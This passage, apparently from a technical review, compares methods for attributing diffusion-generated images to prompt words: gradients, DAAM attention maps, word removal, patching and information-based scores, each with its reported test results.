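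Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, replace the small classifier with a language model that answers questions about an unfinished picture. They trained it on about 2.5 million questions and answers, with activations from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium as input. At step 6 of 28, it described the final picture more accurately than a vision-language model given the predicted clean image. Researchers can then differentiate the probability of an answer in ordinary words, so a new question does not need a new classifier. The paper used attribution patching to rank the generator's components by their effect on a chosen attribute, and changing the top-ranked components changed that attribute in the pictures.

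In a second, more direct test of the gradients, Yamamoto and colleagues used them to train a small addition to the generator that steers it towards an attribute, and counted how often this worked without changing the picture too much. At a DreamSim distance of at most 0.3 from the original pictures, the success rate was 40.6%, compared with 16.4% for gradients from the vision-language model, which had to pass through the predicted clean image. An early predicted clean image is blurry, so a reader of activations plausibly gives a more useful gradient at that stage.

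### What the successful methods have in common

None of these methods attributes an unmodified generator's finished picture to the words in the prompt. B-cos diffusion attributes finished pictures to words, but it requires a network rebuilt for the purpose, which reduces quality. DifFRACT alters the network temporarily and explains one feature at one step. DF-CAM leaves the network unchanged and explains a sum of predicted noise, while Shi et al. and Yamamoto et al. explain the output of a second model that takes the activations as input.

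The narrower questions also allowed better tests. A researcher can suppress a single feature in the original generator and look at the resulting picture. The evidence for DifFRACT and for attribution to sparse features comes mainly from such interventions. The B-cos word scores have had no comparable test, and DF-CAM's heatmaps do not correspond to particular words.

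## What do attention maps show, and what do they leave out?

Cross-attention maps provide a separate heatmap for each word of the prompt, which DF-CAM does not. Tang and colleagues, who had ruled out gradients as too computationally demanding, built their attribution method, DAAM (diffusion attentive attribution maps), on these maps.

### How DAAM builds a map

To make the map for "hat", DAAM collects every attention weight that any image position gave to the token "hat". There are many of them. The U-Net has cross-attention layers at several resolutions, each layer has several heads, which are parallel copies of the attention calculation with their own parameters, and all of them run at every timestep. The deepest layers have the coarsest grids, so DAAM enlarges each map to the size of the image by smooth interpolation. It then adds them all up:

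$$D_k[x,y] = \sum_{t}\sum_{i}\sum_{h}\tilde F^{(i)}_{t,h,k}[x,y]$$

Here $\tilde F^{(i)}_{t,h,k}$ is the enlarged map of token $k$ from layer $i$ and head $h$ at timestep $t$. The sum is a soft heatmap. To get a mask with a sharp edge, DAAM keeps only the pixels that reach a fraction $\tau$ of the map's own highest value:

$$D_k[x,y] \ge \tau \max_{x',y'} D_k[x',y']$$

Unlike integrated gradients (IG), DAAM's formula does not include an output to explain. The softmax weights at each image position add up to 1, so the maps of all tokens, including markers and padding, add up to the same constant at every pixel, equal to the number of attention maps summed for each token. Because this total is the same whatever the picture shows, it does not measure how much the prompt changed anything, while IG scores add up to a change in the output.

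### Tests against outlines and human ratings

Tang and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 2.0 with 30 steps on 100 captions from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and on 100 more captions whose nouns they had swapped at random. They outlined the objects in the generated pictures by hand. For each noun they divided the area that mask and outline share by the area that at least one of them covers. The average of this ratio is the mean intersection over union, or mIoU, here in percent for the ordinary captions:

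| Method | COCO's 80 object classes | All countable nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Mask2Former | 84.0 | 32.5 |
| CLIPSeg | 78.6 | 71.6 |
| DAAM, $\tau = 0.4$ | 64.8 | 60.7 |
| STEGO | 35.8 | 53.6 |
| Marking the whole image | 20.4 | 21.1 |

Mask2Former learned from outlines of COCO's 80 classes and fails outside them. CLIPSeg learned from outlines paired with text, and STEGO learned without outlines. DAAM had no training for the task, so coming within 11 points of CLIPSeg on all nouns is a good result. It scored nearly as well on the captions with swapped nouns, at 60.8 and 58.3.

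People can't outline a word like "running" in an image, so for other kinds of word Tang and colleagues asked people to rate the maps from bad to excellent. They sampled 200 words from each of 14 parts of speech, with three raters per word. They dropped every word that any rater found too abstract, which left six parts of speech with enough ratings. Maps for nouns, proper nouns, verbs and adjectives averaged about "good", and those for numerals and adverbs were closer to "fair".

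These tests show that the maps agree with object outlines and look reasonable to people. Neither test involved changing a word or an attention weight and checking the effect on the picture, so neither shows that the word caused the pixels. Tang and colleagues describe the ratings as evidence of plausibility, and acknowledge that the map for "quickly" might explain "running" just as well.

### What the weights omit

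An attention weight is only half of what a position receives from a word. At position $p$, a head outputs

$$o_p = \sum_k a_{pk}\,v_k$$

where $a_{pk}$ is the weight on token $k$ and $v_k$, the value vector, is the content that the token supplies. DAAM keeps the first factor and drops the second.

One of Tang and colleagues' own experiments shows how much this can matter. They generated "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", then replaced "rusty" with "metallic" and "wooden" while keeping all the cross-attention maps from the "rusty" version. The shed turned grey with the metallic shovel and wooden with the wooden one. The three adjectives had identical maps, so the differences between the pictures must have come from the content. Tang and colleagues present the experiment as a case of adjectives spreading beyond their nouns, which DAAM also detects. Across 1,000 prompts, an adjective's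 map covered 78% of its noun's map, while the noun's map covered 62% of the adjective's.

The size of a weight is also a poor guide to influence. Yi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, found that the marker at the start of the prompt takes more than 90% of the attention in Stable Diffusion 1.5. *Unveiling and Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-image Diffusion Models through Cross Attention* (2024) reports over 80% at every step for ordinary pictures. That marker carries no information about the prompt, so the words affect the picture only through the small share of attention that remains. DAAM's threshold hides these proportions because it compares each map only with its own maximum, so a word still gets a highlighted region even if it received hardly any attention or its object is missing from the picture.

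Attention weights are also never negative. In DifFRACT's stop-sign example, "white" counted against the red feature, but its attention map would still be positive. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) argues that a faithful explanation must get both the sign and the size of an effect right, and that most tests of attention have checked only the size.

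The text encoder mixes information between words, which also limits what a word's map can show. Yi and colleagues took pairs of prompts such as "a blue bird" and "a brown chair" and swapped their end markers, including the copies used as padding. The pictures mostly showed the object from the prompt that supplied the end markers, though colours often still came from the words. If the bird prompt produces a chair this way, it contains no word "chair" to map, and the map for "bird" does not explain the chair. The padding mattered much less in the earlier tests on Stable Diffusion 2, which did not make it conflict with the words. Yi and colleagues think the large number of end markers contributed to the swap's effect. *STEDiff* (2026), citing other studies, describes the concepts in the padding embeddings as too entangled to change separately.

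### Late maps of a finished object

A half-formed hat can pass to later layers through the residual stream and to later steps through the noisy image, without further attention to the word "hat".

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Diffusion via Temporal Attention Decomposition*, measured how soon the word becomes dispensable. In Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 25 steps, the outputs of cross-attention stopped changing much after 5 to 10 steps. Replacing the prompt with the null prompt after step 10 barely altered an example picture, and average image quality over the COCO captions even improved slightly. Withholding the prompt during the first 10 steps instead made the pictures much worse. Yi and colleagues ran a similar test on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 50 steps and compared the results with normal pictures using CLIP:

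| Steps without the prompt | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | PixArt-Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Last 20 of 50 | 0.996 | 0.935 |
| Last 30 of 50 | 0.971 | 0.744 |
| All 50 | 0.539 | 0.522 |

The prompt remains important for longer in PixArt-Alpha, a diffusion transformer, so the cut-off depends on the model.

DAAM weights every step equally. If the proportions in Liu and colleagues' experiment carry over, about 60% of the maps it sums come from steps that didn't need the prompt. Yet Tang and colleagues found that including all timesteps improves the maps' agreement with object outlines, probably because the object is clearest in the late steps, where its positions match the word best. A map can therefore fit the outline better even as the word's direct influence fades, so agreement with outlines is a weak test of attribution.

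### The argument over attention as explanation

Language model researchers had this argument before DAAM existed. *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) tested text classifiers on data such as film reviews. Randomly shuffling the attention weights often barely changed the prediction, and the researchers could construct very different weights that gave nearly the same prediction. These problems were smaller in simpler models that did not mix information between words before attention, so the mixing is probably part of the cause.

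Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied that such results do not make attention useless as an explanation. They held that attention is an explanation, but not the only one. They proposed four tests for deciding when attention can serve as an explanation, as *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recounts. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concludes that theory has not settled the matter.

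Defenders of attention maps have better evidence for image generators than for text classifiers, because changing the maps changes the picture in a predictable way. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) reuses the maps from one generation in another with a changed prompt, and the new picture keeps the old layout, so the weights help determine where things go. Together with the shovel experiment, this suggests that the weights mainly control where things appear, which is what matters for localisation and editing, while the value vectors mainly control what appears there.

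The maps also help predict failures. When Tang and colleagues asked for two objects, such as a giraffe and a zebra, both appeared in 72 to 78% of the pictures whose two maps overlapped little, but in only 10 to 36% of those with high overlap. *Diffusion Probe* (2026) uses maps from the first steps to predict the quality of a picture before the model has finished it. If an object will appear in the picture, its word quickly gets a compact, stable map, while the maps for objects that fail to appear tend to scatter or jump about.

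DAAM adds almost no computation to image generation and remains in use. Xiao and Legrady (2026) built a tool that displays DAAM's maps step by step. In *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models*, they warn that viewers may mistake the maps for proof of causation.

A test in another kind of model suggests that much of the trouble lies in treating all heads alike. Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, studied models that answer questions about pictures. They hid regions of the picture from the model and scored how well each attribution method predicted the effect on its answer. The results for Qwen3-VL were:

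| Method | Score | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Average attention | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Input gradient | 0.64 | 2.80 |
| AttnLRP, which traces relevance back through the layers | 0.71 | 2.60 |
| Attention with a learned weight for each head | 0.72 | 0.024 |

Averaging attention equally across heads did only a little better than chance. The same attention weights did as well as the best backward method once Kang and colleagues had learned how much each head should count, which took 2,000 examples and about four and a half hours on one GPU. The numbers may differ for image generators, but DAAM also weights all heads equally.

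### Weighting attention by its gradient

Gradients offer a way to weight the attention without separate training. Choose an output $F$, such as a score for one region, and multiply each attention weight by the derivative of $F$ with respect to it. By the formula for $o_p$ above,

$$a_{pk}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_{pk}} = \left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial o_p}\right)^{\!\top}\!\big(a_{pk}\,v_k\big)$$

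The right-hand side is a first-order estimate of what the content from token $k$ contributed to $F$ at that position. It includes the value vector and the effects of later layers, since the derivative passes through those layers. Suppose "monkey" has an attention weight of 0.06 and "hat" 0.04 at some position, and the derivatives are −1 and 5. Attention alone ranks "monkey" first. The products are −0.06 and 0.20, so "hat" raised $F$ and "monkey" slightly lowered it.

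Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, developed a fuller version for classifiers. They criticise the use of attention scores alone as "myopic" because it ignores the values and every other kind of layer. Their method first passes a relevance score $R$ backwards from the chosen class through the whole network. For each block $b$ it then computes

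$$\bar A^{(b)} = I + \mathbb{E}_h\big(\nabla A^{(b)} \odot R^{(b)}\big)^{+}$$

and multiplies the results for all blocks. $\mathbb{E}_h$ averages over heads, the plus sign keeps only positive values, and the identity matrix $I$ stands for what the residual stream carries past the attention layer. An older method, rollout, uses $I + \mathbb{E}_h A^{(b)}$ instead and so gives the same map for every class.

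*ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) compared such methods on 4,276 photographs with object outlines. With CLIP as the model, raw attention reached an mIoU of 46.4, rollout reached 55.4, and Chefer and colleagues' method reached 62.0. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) lists two recent systems that multiply each cross-attention weight by its gradient. One uses the product to make a first guess at where a camouflaged object is.

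For a denoiser at one timestep, the simple product of attention and gradient needs only one forward and one backward pass. But it still requires a choice of $F$, gradients can still saturate, and the text encoder still mixes information between tokens. Keeping only positive values, as Chefer and colleagues do, would also remove the negative contribution of "white" from the explanation of a red stop sign.

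### Maps between two images

Some generators take a reference picture in place of a prompt, for example a garment to fit onto a photographed person. Park and Jang (2024), in *I²AM*, extended DAAM's sums over timesteps, heads and layers to these models. Both sides of the attention are now grids of image patches, so they draw maps in two directions. With $Q$ from the generated picture and $K$ from the reference, these are

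$$M_r = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right), \qquad M_g = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{KQ^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

Averaging $M_r$ over the generated patches shows which parts of the reference received most attention. Averaging $M_g$ over the reference patches shows which parts of the generated picture correspond most strongly to the reference. The generator uses the weights in $M_r$, but it never computes $M_g$, which normalises the same comparisons in the other direction. $M_g$ therefore measures similarity, not the flow of information.

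Averaging can also mislead. In one clothing example, the averaged map of the reference seemed to show that the model had not used the garment's logo, while the map for a single generated patch showed what that patch had taken from the reference. Separate maps for each layer showed basic colours in the early layers and details such as logos and buttons in the deeper ones.

Park and Jang also derived a score for how well the attention maps agree with the mask in models that fill in a masked area. They report that it correlates strongly with established measures of image quality. The maps are therefore useful for finding faults in a model, although this correlation doesn't show which reference pixels caused which output.

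### Diffusion transformers with joint attention

The joint attention of Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux has four kinds of weight: image to image, image to text, text to image and text to text. The weights with which image tokens attend to text are the nearest equivalent of a cross-attention map, although the text tokens also contain information from the image. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) suggests that later layers use this information to refine the picture.

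*Seg4Diff* (2025) found that a few layers in Stable Diffusion 3 do most of the matching between words and image regions. The ninth block stood out because its maps fitted object outlines best and its value vectors for text were much larger than those for image tokens. The researchers then blurred the image-to-text weights of one layer at a time and generated the pictures again. Blurring the layers that match words to regions produced pictures that contradicted the prompt, while blurring others changed little. This is evidence that those layers help make the picture follow the prompt, but it rests on example pictures and concerns whole layers, not single words.

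In the same work, the maps of individual padding tokens highlighted coherent objects and parts of objects even when the entire prompt consisted of padding tokens. These tokens don't name anything, so a sharp map in the shape of a bear does not show that the token's meaning had anything to do with the bear.

Helbling and colleagues replace the weights altogether. Their method, ConceptAttention, adds extra tokens for concepts such as "cat" and "sky" to Flux. In every layer the concept tokens take in information from the image and from one another, but the image and prompt tokens ignore them, so the picture stays the same. The map compares the attention outputs of the image patches, $o_x$, with those of the concepts, $o_c$:

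$$\phi = \mathrm{softmax}\big(o_x\,o_c^{\top}\big)$$

The researchers average this over the last 10 of 18 joint layers. They tested it on real photographs with noise added, since outlines for these already exist. The mIoU scores were:

| Method | One main object | Several objects |
|---|---|---|
| DAAM on SDXL | 64.6 | 11.0 |
| Flux cross-attention | 59.9 | 27.0 |
| ConceptAttention | 71.0 | 51.4 |

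The outputs contain the content that attention weights leave out, which may explain part of the gain. But content alone is not enough, as comparing value vectors directly gave only 29.7 on the first test. *MMDiff* (2026) has since used the same kind of concept tokens to guide dense prediction, the labelling of every pixel.

ConceptAttention can locate the sky in a picture even when the word "sky" isn't in the prompt. This makes it better than DAAM at locating things, but further from being an attribution method, because no information flows from a concept token to the image. The token cannot have caused any part of the picture, even if its map closely follows an object's outline.

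## What changes when words are removed, and which method predicts it?

The most direct way to find out whether a word affected a picture is to delete it from the prompt and generate the picture again. Leave-one-out does this for each word in turn. If $x(c,z)$ is the picture from prompt $c$ and seed $z$, and $c_{-i}$ is the prompt without word $i$, the word's score is

$$L_i = F\big(x(c,z)\big) - F\big(x(c_{-i},z)\big)$$

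Both generations use the same seed, so only the prompt differs. $F$ can be any output, such as a detector's score for a hat. Subtracting one picture from the other, pixel by pixel, gives a map of the differences. The method needs no derivatives or access to the network's internals.

This makes leave-one-out the obvious check on gradients and attention maps. But its result depends on what replaces the word and on how much of the image changes when the word is removed.

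### What takes the word's place

Deleting "hat" from "monkey with hat walking" leaves the odd phrase "monkey with walking". It also moves "walking" one position forward and changes its embedding. In language models, *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) avoids the shift in position by blocking attention to a token instead of deleting it. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes another method, ReAgent, which replaces the token with a plausible alternative. "Monkey with scarf walking" is a normal prompt, but the score then compares a hat with a scarf.

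Masking words can damage the sentence and badly distort the scores. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) gives a hypothetical example in which an attribute raises the output by 1 if the surrounding text is intact, while masking that text lowers the output by $C$. Averaging each one's effect over both orders of switching them on gives the attribute a score of ½ and the text a score of $C+½$. With $C=9$, the attribute gets 5% of the credit, even though rewording the text without changing its meaning would have no effect on the output.

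Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the Flow*, leave the prompt intact and replace the text encoder's outputs at chosen positions with the same kind of clean padding as in *Padding Tone*. The remaining tokens still contain whatever they absorbed from the replaced ones. They used 1,053 prompts with five seeds each, and used a vision-language model to check whether the object appeared in each image. Its answers agreed with human annotators about 93% of the time.

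They first kept only one token at a time. In Flux-schnell, 89% of the words and phrases they tested had at least one token that could produce the right object by itself, and usually only one or two. For example, the encoder splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an", and "lic" alone produces a pelican. They then silenced every token that could not produce the object by itself, and 98.9% of the prompts that had produced correct pictures still did. Overall accuracy rose from 83.5% to 87.0%, a net gain of about 12 prompts out of 339.

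An attribution to the encoder's outputs can therefore be correct even if it assigns almost nothing to "pe". The letters still matter, because without them "lic" would probably not mean a pelican.

Kaplan and colleagues also tested how often one object's tokens carry another object. They generated two pictures from each item's tokens, one with the tokens encoded within the prompt and one with them encoded alone, and checked whether anything else from the prompt appeared only in the first. This happened in 11% of 15,950 pairs. Visible leakage is therefore rarer than Flux's encoder allows, since every token can draw on every other. In SDXL-Turbo, whose encoders come from CLIP, one summary token carries most of the meaning and the individual word tokens carry little, so silencing one word's output is a poor test. This fits Azarian and colleagues' failures in Stable Diffusion.

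When leakage does occur, it can determine what the picture shows. For "a standing zebra to the right of a city bus station", Flux draws a zebra crossing. When Kaplan and colleagues encoded "standing zebra" alone and replaced the original tokens with the result, Flux drew the animal. Over 110 prompts with similar ambiguities, this reduced misreadings in Flux-schnell from 94% to 14%. A map of the word "zebra" over the crossing would have correctly shown where the token acted, but not that the words "bus station" caused the misreading.

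### Removing a word and inspecting each attention head

Removing a word can also show which parts of the network respond to it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Cross-Attention Interventions*, Maliha and Hougen (2026) delete one word at a fixed seed and record every cross-attention head in Stable Diffusion. Each head's "spike score" is the divergence between the distributions of its contributions across tokens before and after the deletion. They report that heads specialise and that a token's role shifts over the timesteps.

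A high spike score shows that a head reacted to the deletion, but the reaction may not have affected the picture, since other heads can compensate. Establishing the head's role requires changing the head itself. *Patch Explorer* (2025) is a tool for doing this at chosen layers and timesteps. Its users found heads for single features, such as a unicorn's horn, and could add the horn to a horse. *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts* ranks heads by their relevance to a concept and checks the ranking by weakening the heads in that order.

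The result also depends on the kind of intervention. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* reports that causal tracing, which restores activations in a damaged run, could not pinpoint where SDXL stores its knowledge of styles and objects. Interventions in the cross-attention layers narrowed the location to a small fraction of the layers.

### Patching one generation into another

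Patching copies activations from one generation into another, so neither prompt needs to have a word removed. *LOCUS* (Huang, 2026) applies it to Janus-Pro, an autoregressive model that generates an image as a sequence of 576 tokens, row by row from the top, rather than by denoising. Huang runs two prompts that differ in one word, such as "a red car" and "a blue car", copies the hidden states for part of the sequence from one run to the other, and records whether the car changes colour.

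Copying the first 48 to 84 tokens was enough to change the count or position of objects in half the cases, while colour, size and material took 163 to 232 tokens. Huang also moved a window of 144 tokens from the top of the picture to the middle. The success rate rose from 29% to 58% for colour and size but fell from 62% to 52% for count and position. The experiment had only 10 to 12 pairs per attribute, so the 95% interval for the difference between these two changes is wide, from 1 to 78 percentage points. Two other autoregressive models showed the same order, with layout first and appearance later.

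Diffusion models also settle layout before detail, but over timesteps instead of token positions. In an autoregressive model, later tokens are also lower in the picture, so Huang checked whether height mattered by placing the same object at different heights. The region that controlled the object's colour moved with it, and copying the last rows never changed the colour.

Methods that look for information inside a network can find it in places where changing it has little effect. A simple classifier could predict an object's colour from the image tokens with 67% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. But pushing the earliest tokens towards a colour overrode a conflicting prompt in only 27% of trials, no better than pushing them in a random direction. Applying the same push to the whole sequence nearly always worked.

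Huang then tested whether the patching results predict which edits work. For 183 failed pictures, Huang tried edits in eight windows along the sequence. The edits repaired 3% of the failures where patching had shown little effect on the failed attribute, and 32% where it had shown the most. The correlation was modest, about 0.26, but the windows were chosen without using the patching results.

### When one word changes the whole picture

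The main objection to leave-one-out is that removing a word can change parts of the image unrelated to that word. *COCO-Counterfactuals* (2023) notes that a minor change to a prompt can produce a very different picture. If deleting "hat" also moves the monkey and turns the forest into a beach, the pixel difference covers the whole image. The deletion caused all of these changes, but few people would say that the word "hat" explains the forest in the original image.

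In the two-image world, changing the prompt's strength $c$ by 0.1 shifts the average output over seeds by about 0.08. A flip from one image to the other changes the output by 2, so roughly 4% of seeds flip and the others barely change. Leave-one-out at a single seed would therefore make the word seem either irrelevant or decisive.

Averaging over seeds gives a stable answer about the prompt in general, but not about any single picture. It also needs enough seeds. If a word matters for 20% of seeds, a sample of five has about a one in three chance of including none of them.

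Another remedy is to keep the two pictures alike by reusing attention maps. *COCO-Counterfactuals* does this with Prompt-to-Prompt to build pairs of pictures that differ only in what the edited word describes. For each pair of captions, it generates 100 pairs of pictures and randomly varies how long the reuse lasts. This suits dataset building, but it gives an incomplete attribution because the reused maps hide any effect the word would have had on the layout.

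A third approach starts from an existing photograph and its caption. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, run a deterministic sampler backwards to find the starting noise that would produce the photograph, then run it forwards from that noise with a word missing from the caption. Usually only the parts of the image related to the word change, though sometimes the whole image does. The result concerns a photograph that the model didn't generate, and the recovered noise depends on the caption used in the backward run. For an image that the model generated with the same sampler, the backward run approximately recovers the original noise, so it has no advantage over fixing the seed.

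Finally, one can remove the word for a single denoiser call while holding the noisy image $x_t$ fixed. This prevents differences from accumulating across steps, but it measures only the word's direct effect at that step.

### Predicting removal from the denoising error

Kong and colleagues build their attribution on this last idea. If a word tells the denoiser something about a picture, the denoiser should remove noise from that picture more accurately with the word than without it. They add fresh noise to the picture at many levels and sum the difference in error:

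$$I_i = \frac12\int \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\Big[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_\lambda,c_{-i})\rVert^2-\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_\lambda,c)\rVert^2\Big]\,d\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is the log signal-to-noise ratio, and $x_\lambda$ is the picture with noise added at that level. For an ideal denoiser, this integral equals $\log p(x\mid c)-\log p(x\mid c_{-i})$, the amount by which the word raises the picture's log-probability. Its average over pictures and captions is the conditional mutual information, a standard measure of how much information the word gives about the picture when the rest of the caption is already known.

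The best possible prediction has an error that is uncorrelated with anything computed from the same input. On average, the difference between the two errors therefore equals the squared difference between the two predictions. This gives a second version, which splits into one value per pixel $j$:

$$I_{i,j} = \frac12\int \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\Big[\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_\lambda,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_\lambda,c_{-i})\big)_j^2\Big]\,d\lambda$$

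The quantity inside the square is the guidance direction with the shortened prompt in place of the null prompt. In the two-image world, a word that determines which image is meant has exactly 1 bit of information, or 0 bits if the rest of the prompt already determines it.

The second version fluctuates less, but it can't be negative, so it doesn't show whether a word made the picture less likely. Both versions assume ideal denoisers, so with a trained network the estimate may be too high or too low.

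Kong and colleagues first used the information score to choose between a correct caption and one with its words reordered. With Stable Diffusion 2.1, the score was correct in 69.1% of cases on a test of relations between objects, compared with 51.4% for a version of CLIP with the same text encoder and 50% for guessing. For "to the left of", the score's accuracy was only 51.2% over 7,741 examples. The denoising error barely depended on which object the caption put on the left, so the score shows that the model has hardly learned this relation.

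Next they compared the maps with object outlines on COCO-IT, a set of 6,927 pairs of photographs and captions that they filtered from COCO. The mIoU scores, in percent, were:

| Method | 1 step | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking the whole image | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| Attention (DAAM) | 37.9 | 34.5 | 35.4 |
| Information | 21.7 | 32.3 | 33.6 |
| Attention and information combined | 38.0 | 42.5 | 42.8 |

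Each method's score uses the threshold that worked best for it. The information maps did slightly worse than attention because they concentrate on informative details, such as an elephant's tusks, and can include things outside the object, such as an aeroplane's vapour trail. The combined method collects DAAM's attention weights from separately noised copies of the photograph, which the information estimate also uses, instead of from consecutive steps, so its gain seems to come from how it samples the noise.

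Attention did better with a single step than with 50. The photograph has almost no noise at that step, so there is hardly anything left to generate. This result is further evidence that outlines are a poor test of causes.

The omission test, which Kong and colleagues ran on 100 photographs, tests causation directly. They removed a word by the backward-and-forward procedure, measured how much the picture changed, and correlated this change with each method's score. The correlation was 0.34 for information and 0.24 for attention across whole images, and 0.27 and 0.21 across pixels.

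Attention often highlighted an object even when removing its word from the caption had no effect. In a picture of a woman in a hospital, the attention map for "bed" marked the bed, but removing "bed" changed nothing because the hospital already implied one. The information score for "bed" was correctly low. The same happened with "airplane" when the caption also contained "turboprop".

Information therefore predicted the effect of removing words better than attention did, but neither predicted it well. Information's correlation of 0.34 accounts for about 12% of the variation between images, and attention's 0.24 for about 6%. The paper gives uncertainties of about 0.01, but a correlation over 100 pictures normally has a standard error of about 0.09, so information's advantage at the image level could be partly chance. The errors were mostly in one direction, because low information generally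 meant little change, while high information sometimes meant a local change and sometimes a new picture. In one example where the change was local, both methods correlated with it at above 0.7. In another, where the whole image changed, the correlations were 0.25 for information and −0.21 for attention.

The information score is also closely related to the change it predicts, since it compares the denoiser with and without the word. With 100 noise levels, it takes at least 200 denoiser calls, more than three ordinary generations, while regenerating the image without the word takes one generation. But regenerating can drift into a different picture, and the score avoids this.

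### Two words that share an effect

The hospital bed example shows that removing a word can have no effect even when the word describes what is in the picture. Two simple functions make this precise. Let $a$ and $b$ be the amounts of two words present, each from 0 to 1. If either word is enough to produce the object, the output is $f = 1-(1-a)(1-b)$. If the object needs both words, the output is $f = ab$. Both functions equal 1 with the full prompt and 0 with both words removed.

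Integrated gradients (IG) follows the path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, where $a=b=\alpha$. Along this path, the derivative with respect to $a$ is $1-\alpha$ for the first function and $\alpha$ for the second. Both average ½, and the same holds for $b$.

| Method | Either word is enough | The object needs both |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |
| Leave-one-out | 0 each | 1 each |
| Each word alone | 1 each | 0 each |
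| Plain gradient at the full prompt | 0 each | 1 each |

All the scores are correct, but they measure different things. Leave-one-out measures whether a word is necessary, given the rest of the prompt. Generating from the word alone, as Kaplan and colleagues do with tokens, measures whether it is sufficient. IG divides the effect of removing both words between them, so its scores add up to 1, while leave-one-out scores add up to 0 or 2. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* draws the same distinction for language models, with the words "costs" and "$200".

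Disagreement between IG and leave-one-out can therefore be informative rather than an error. The words may be able to replace each other if their leave-one-out scores are well below their IG scores, and may depend on each other if the leave-one-out scores are well above. IG alone cannot distinguish these cases because it gives the same scores in both.

Conditional information behaves like leave-one-out here. Kong and colleagues found that for nouns, the information in a word alone and its conditional information, given the rest of the caption, correlated at 0.89. For more abstract words, such as adverbs and prepositions, the correlation was 0.17, and most of the conditional values were close to zero because the rest of the caption usually made these words redundant.

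Zawar, Dewan and colleagues (2024), in *DiffusionPID*, try to measure such relations directly. They split the information that two words give about a pixel into four parts:

$$i(y_1,y_2;x) = r + u_1 + u_2 + s$$

The redundancy $r$ is what both words provide, $u_1$ and $u_2$ are what only the first or only the second provides, and the synergy $s$ is what appears only when they occur together. For the prompt "he swung a baseball bat", Stable Diffusion 2.1 showed high synergy between "baseball" and "bat", since "baseball" rules out the animal meaning of "bat". "Bed" and "mattress" showed high redundancy in the image region containing the bed.

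They then removed words that the maps marked as redundant. Removing "mouse" from a prompt with a mouse and a laptop barely changed the picture, while removing "laptop" changed it drastically. Removing "cow" also made little difference to a picture of a giraffe with a cow's face. DAAM's maps and the conditional information of Kong and colleagues were both high for "mouse" and "cow". These are selected examples without an overall success rate, but they show that removing a word with high conditional information does not always change the picture much.

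The definition of redundancy is a weakness, however. Let $h_k$ be the surprise of word $k$, the negative logarithm of its probability according to a language model, and $i_k$ its information about the pixel. Zawar and colleagues compute

$$r = \min_k h_k - \min_k\,(h_k-i_k)$$

If two words are equally common, their redundancy is the larger of $i_1$ and $i_2$. For example, if each word has a surprise of 5 bits and they provide 2 and 0 bits of information, their redundancy is 2 bits, even though the second word provides no information that could overlap with the first. A bright redundancy map is therefore weak evidence that two words share a meaning. Removing each word separately, and then both together, tests this more directly.

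### What a fair comparison would need

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have compared IG, attention maps and word removal on the same generated images. Kong and colleagues compared attention and information with word removal, but they used photographs and did not test gradient-based methods. One test compared DF-RISE with DF-CAM, but both methods score regions of the image, not words. It is therefore unknown whether IG predicts the effect of removing a word better than attention does in an image generator.

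A fair comparison would use the same pictures, seeds and output for every method. One standard test removes the highest-scoring inputs first and tracks how fast the output falls. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about pictures, sorts the tokens by the size of their scores, divides them into at most 20 groups, and removes one group after another. It replaces question tokens with padding and blurs the matching parts of the picture. This takes at most 21 runs, while testing each token separately could take hundreds.

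The word-removal test needs a random removal order as a baseline. *From What to How* (2025) included this baseline in a similar test on CLIP, removing internal features instead of words. Random order did worst in every setting. IG and activation times gradient both did well, and IG was generally better once many features had been removed. This is encouraging for gradient-based attribution, but the result may not carry over to diffusion generators, which usually run over many steps, while CLIP computes its output in one pass.

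The way words are removed can favour one method. If IG uses padding as its baseline and the test also replaces words with padding, IG's scores are already based on the change being tested. Repeating the test with the words deleted would show whether IG still performs best.

With a short prompt, one can test every combination of words. Each of the four words in "monkey with hat walking" can be kept or removed, which gives 16 combinations. At two seconds per generation, these take 32 seconds for one seed and about 11 minutes for 20 seeds. The results show the effect of removing each word, of each word alone, and of every pair, so one can check each method against the effect it is meant to measure. Ten words have 1,024 combinations, so the test soon becomes impractical as prompts get longer.

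Another necessary test is to replace the denoiser's trained weights with random ones and recompute the attributions on the same saved noisy images. If a map keeps its outline, it reflects shapes in the image rather than what the model learned about the word. Attention maps may be vulnerable to this, since similar image positions can get similar weights even in an untrained layer.

Repeating the experiment over many seeds shows whether a result depends on one unusual picture. But scores that vary between seeds are not necessarily unreliable, because a word can matter in one picture and not in another. It is better to compare each score with the effect of removing the word at the same seed, then average the agreement across seeds.

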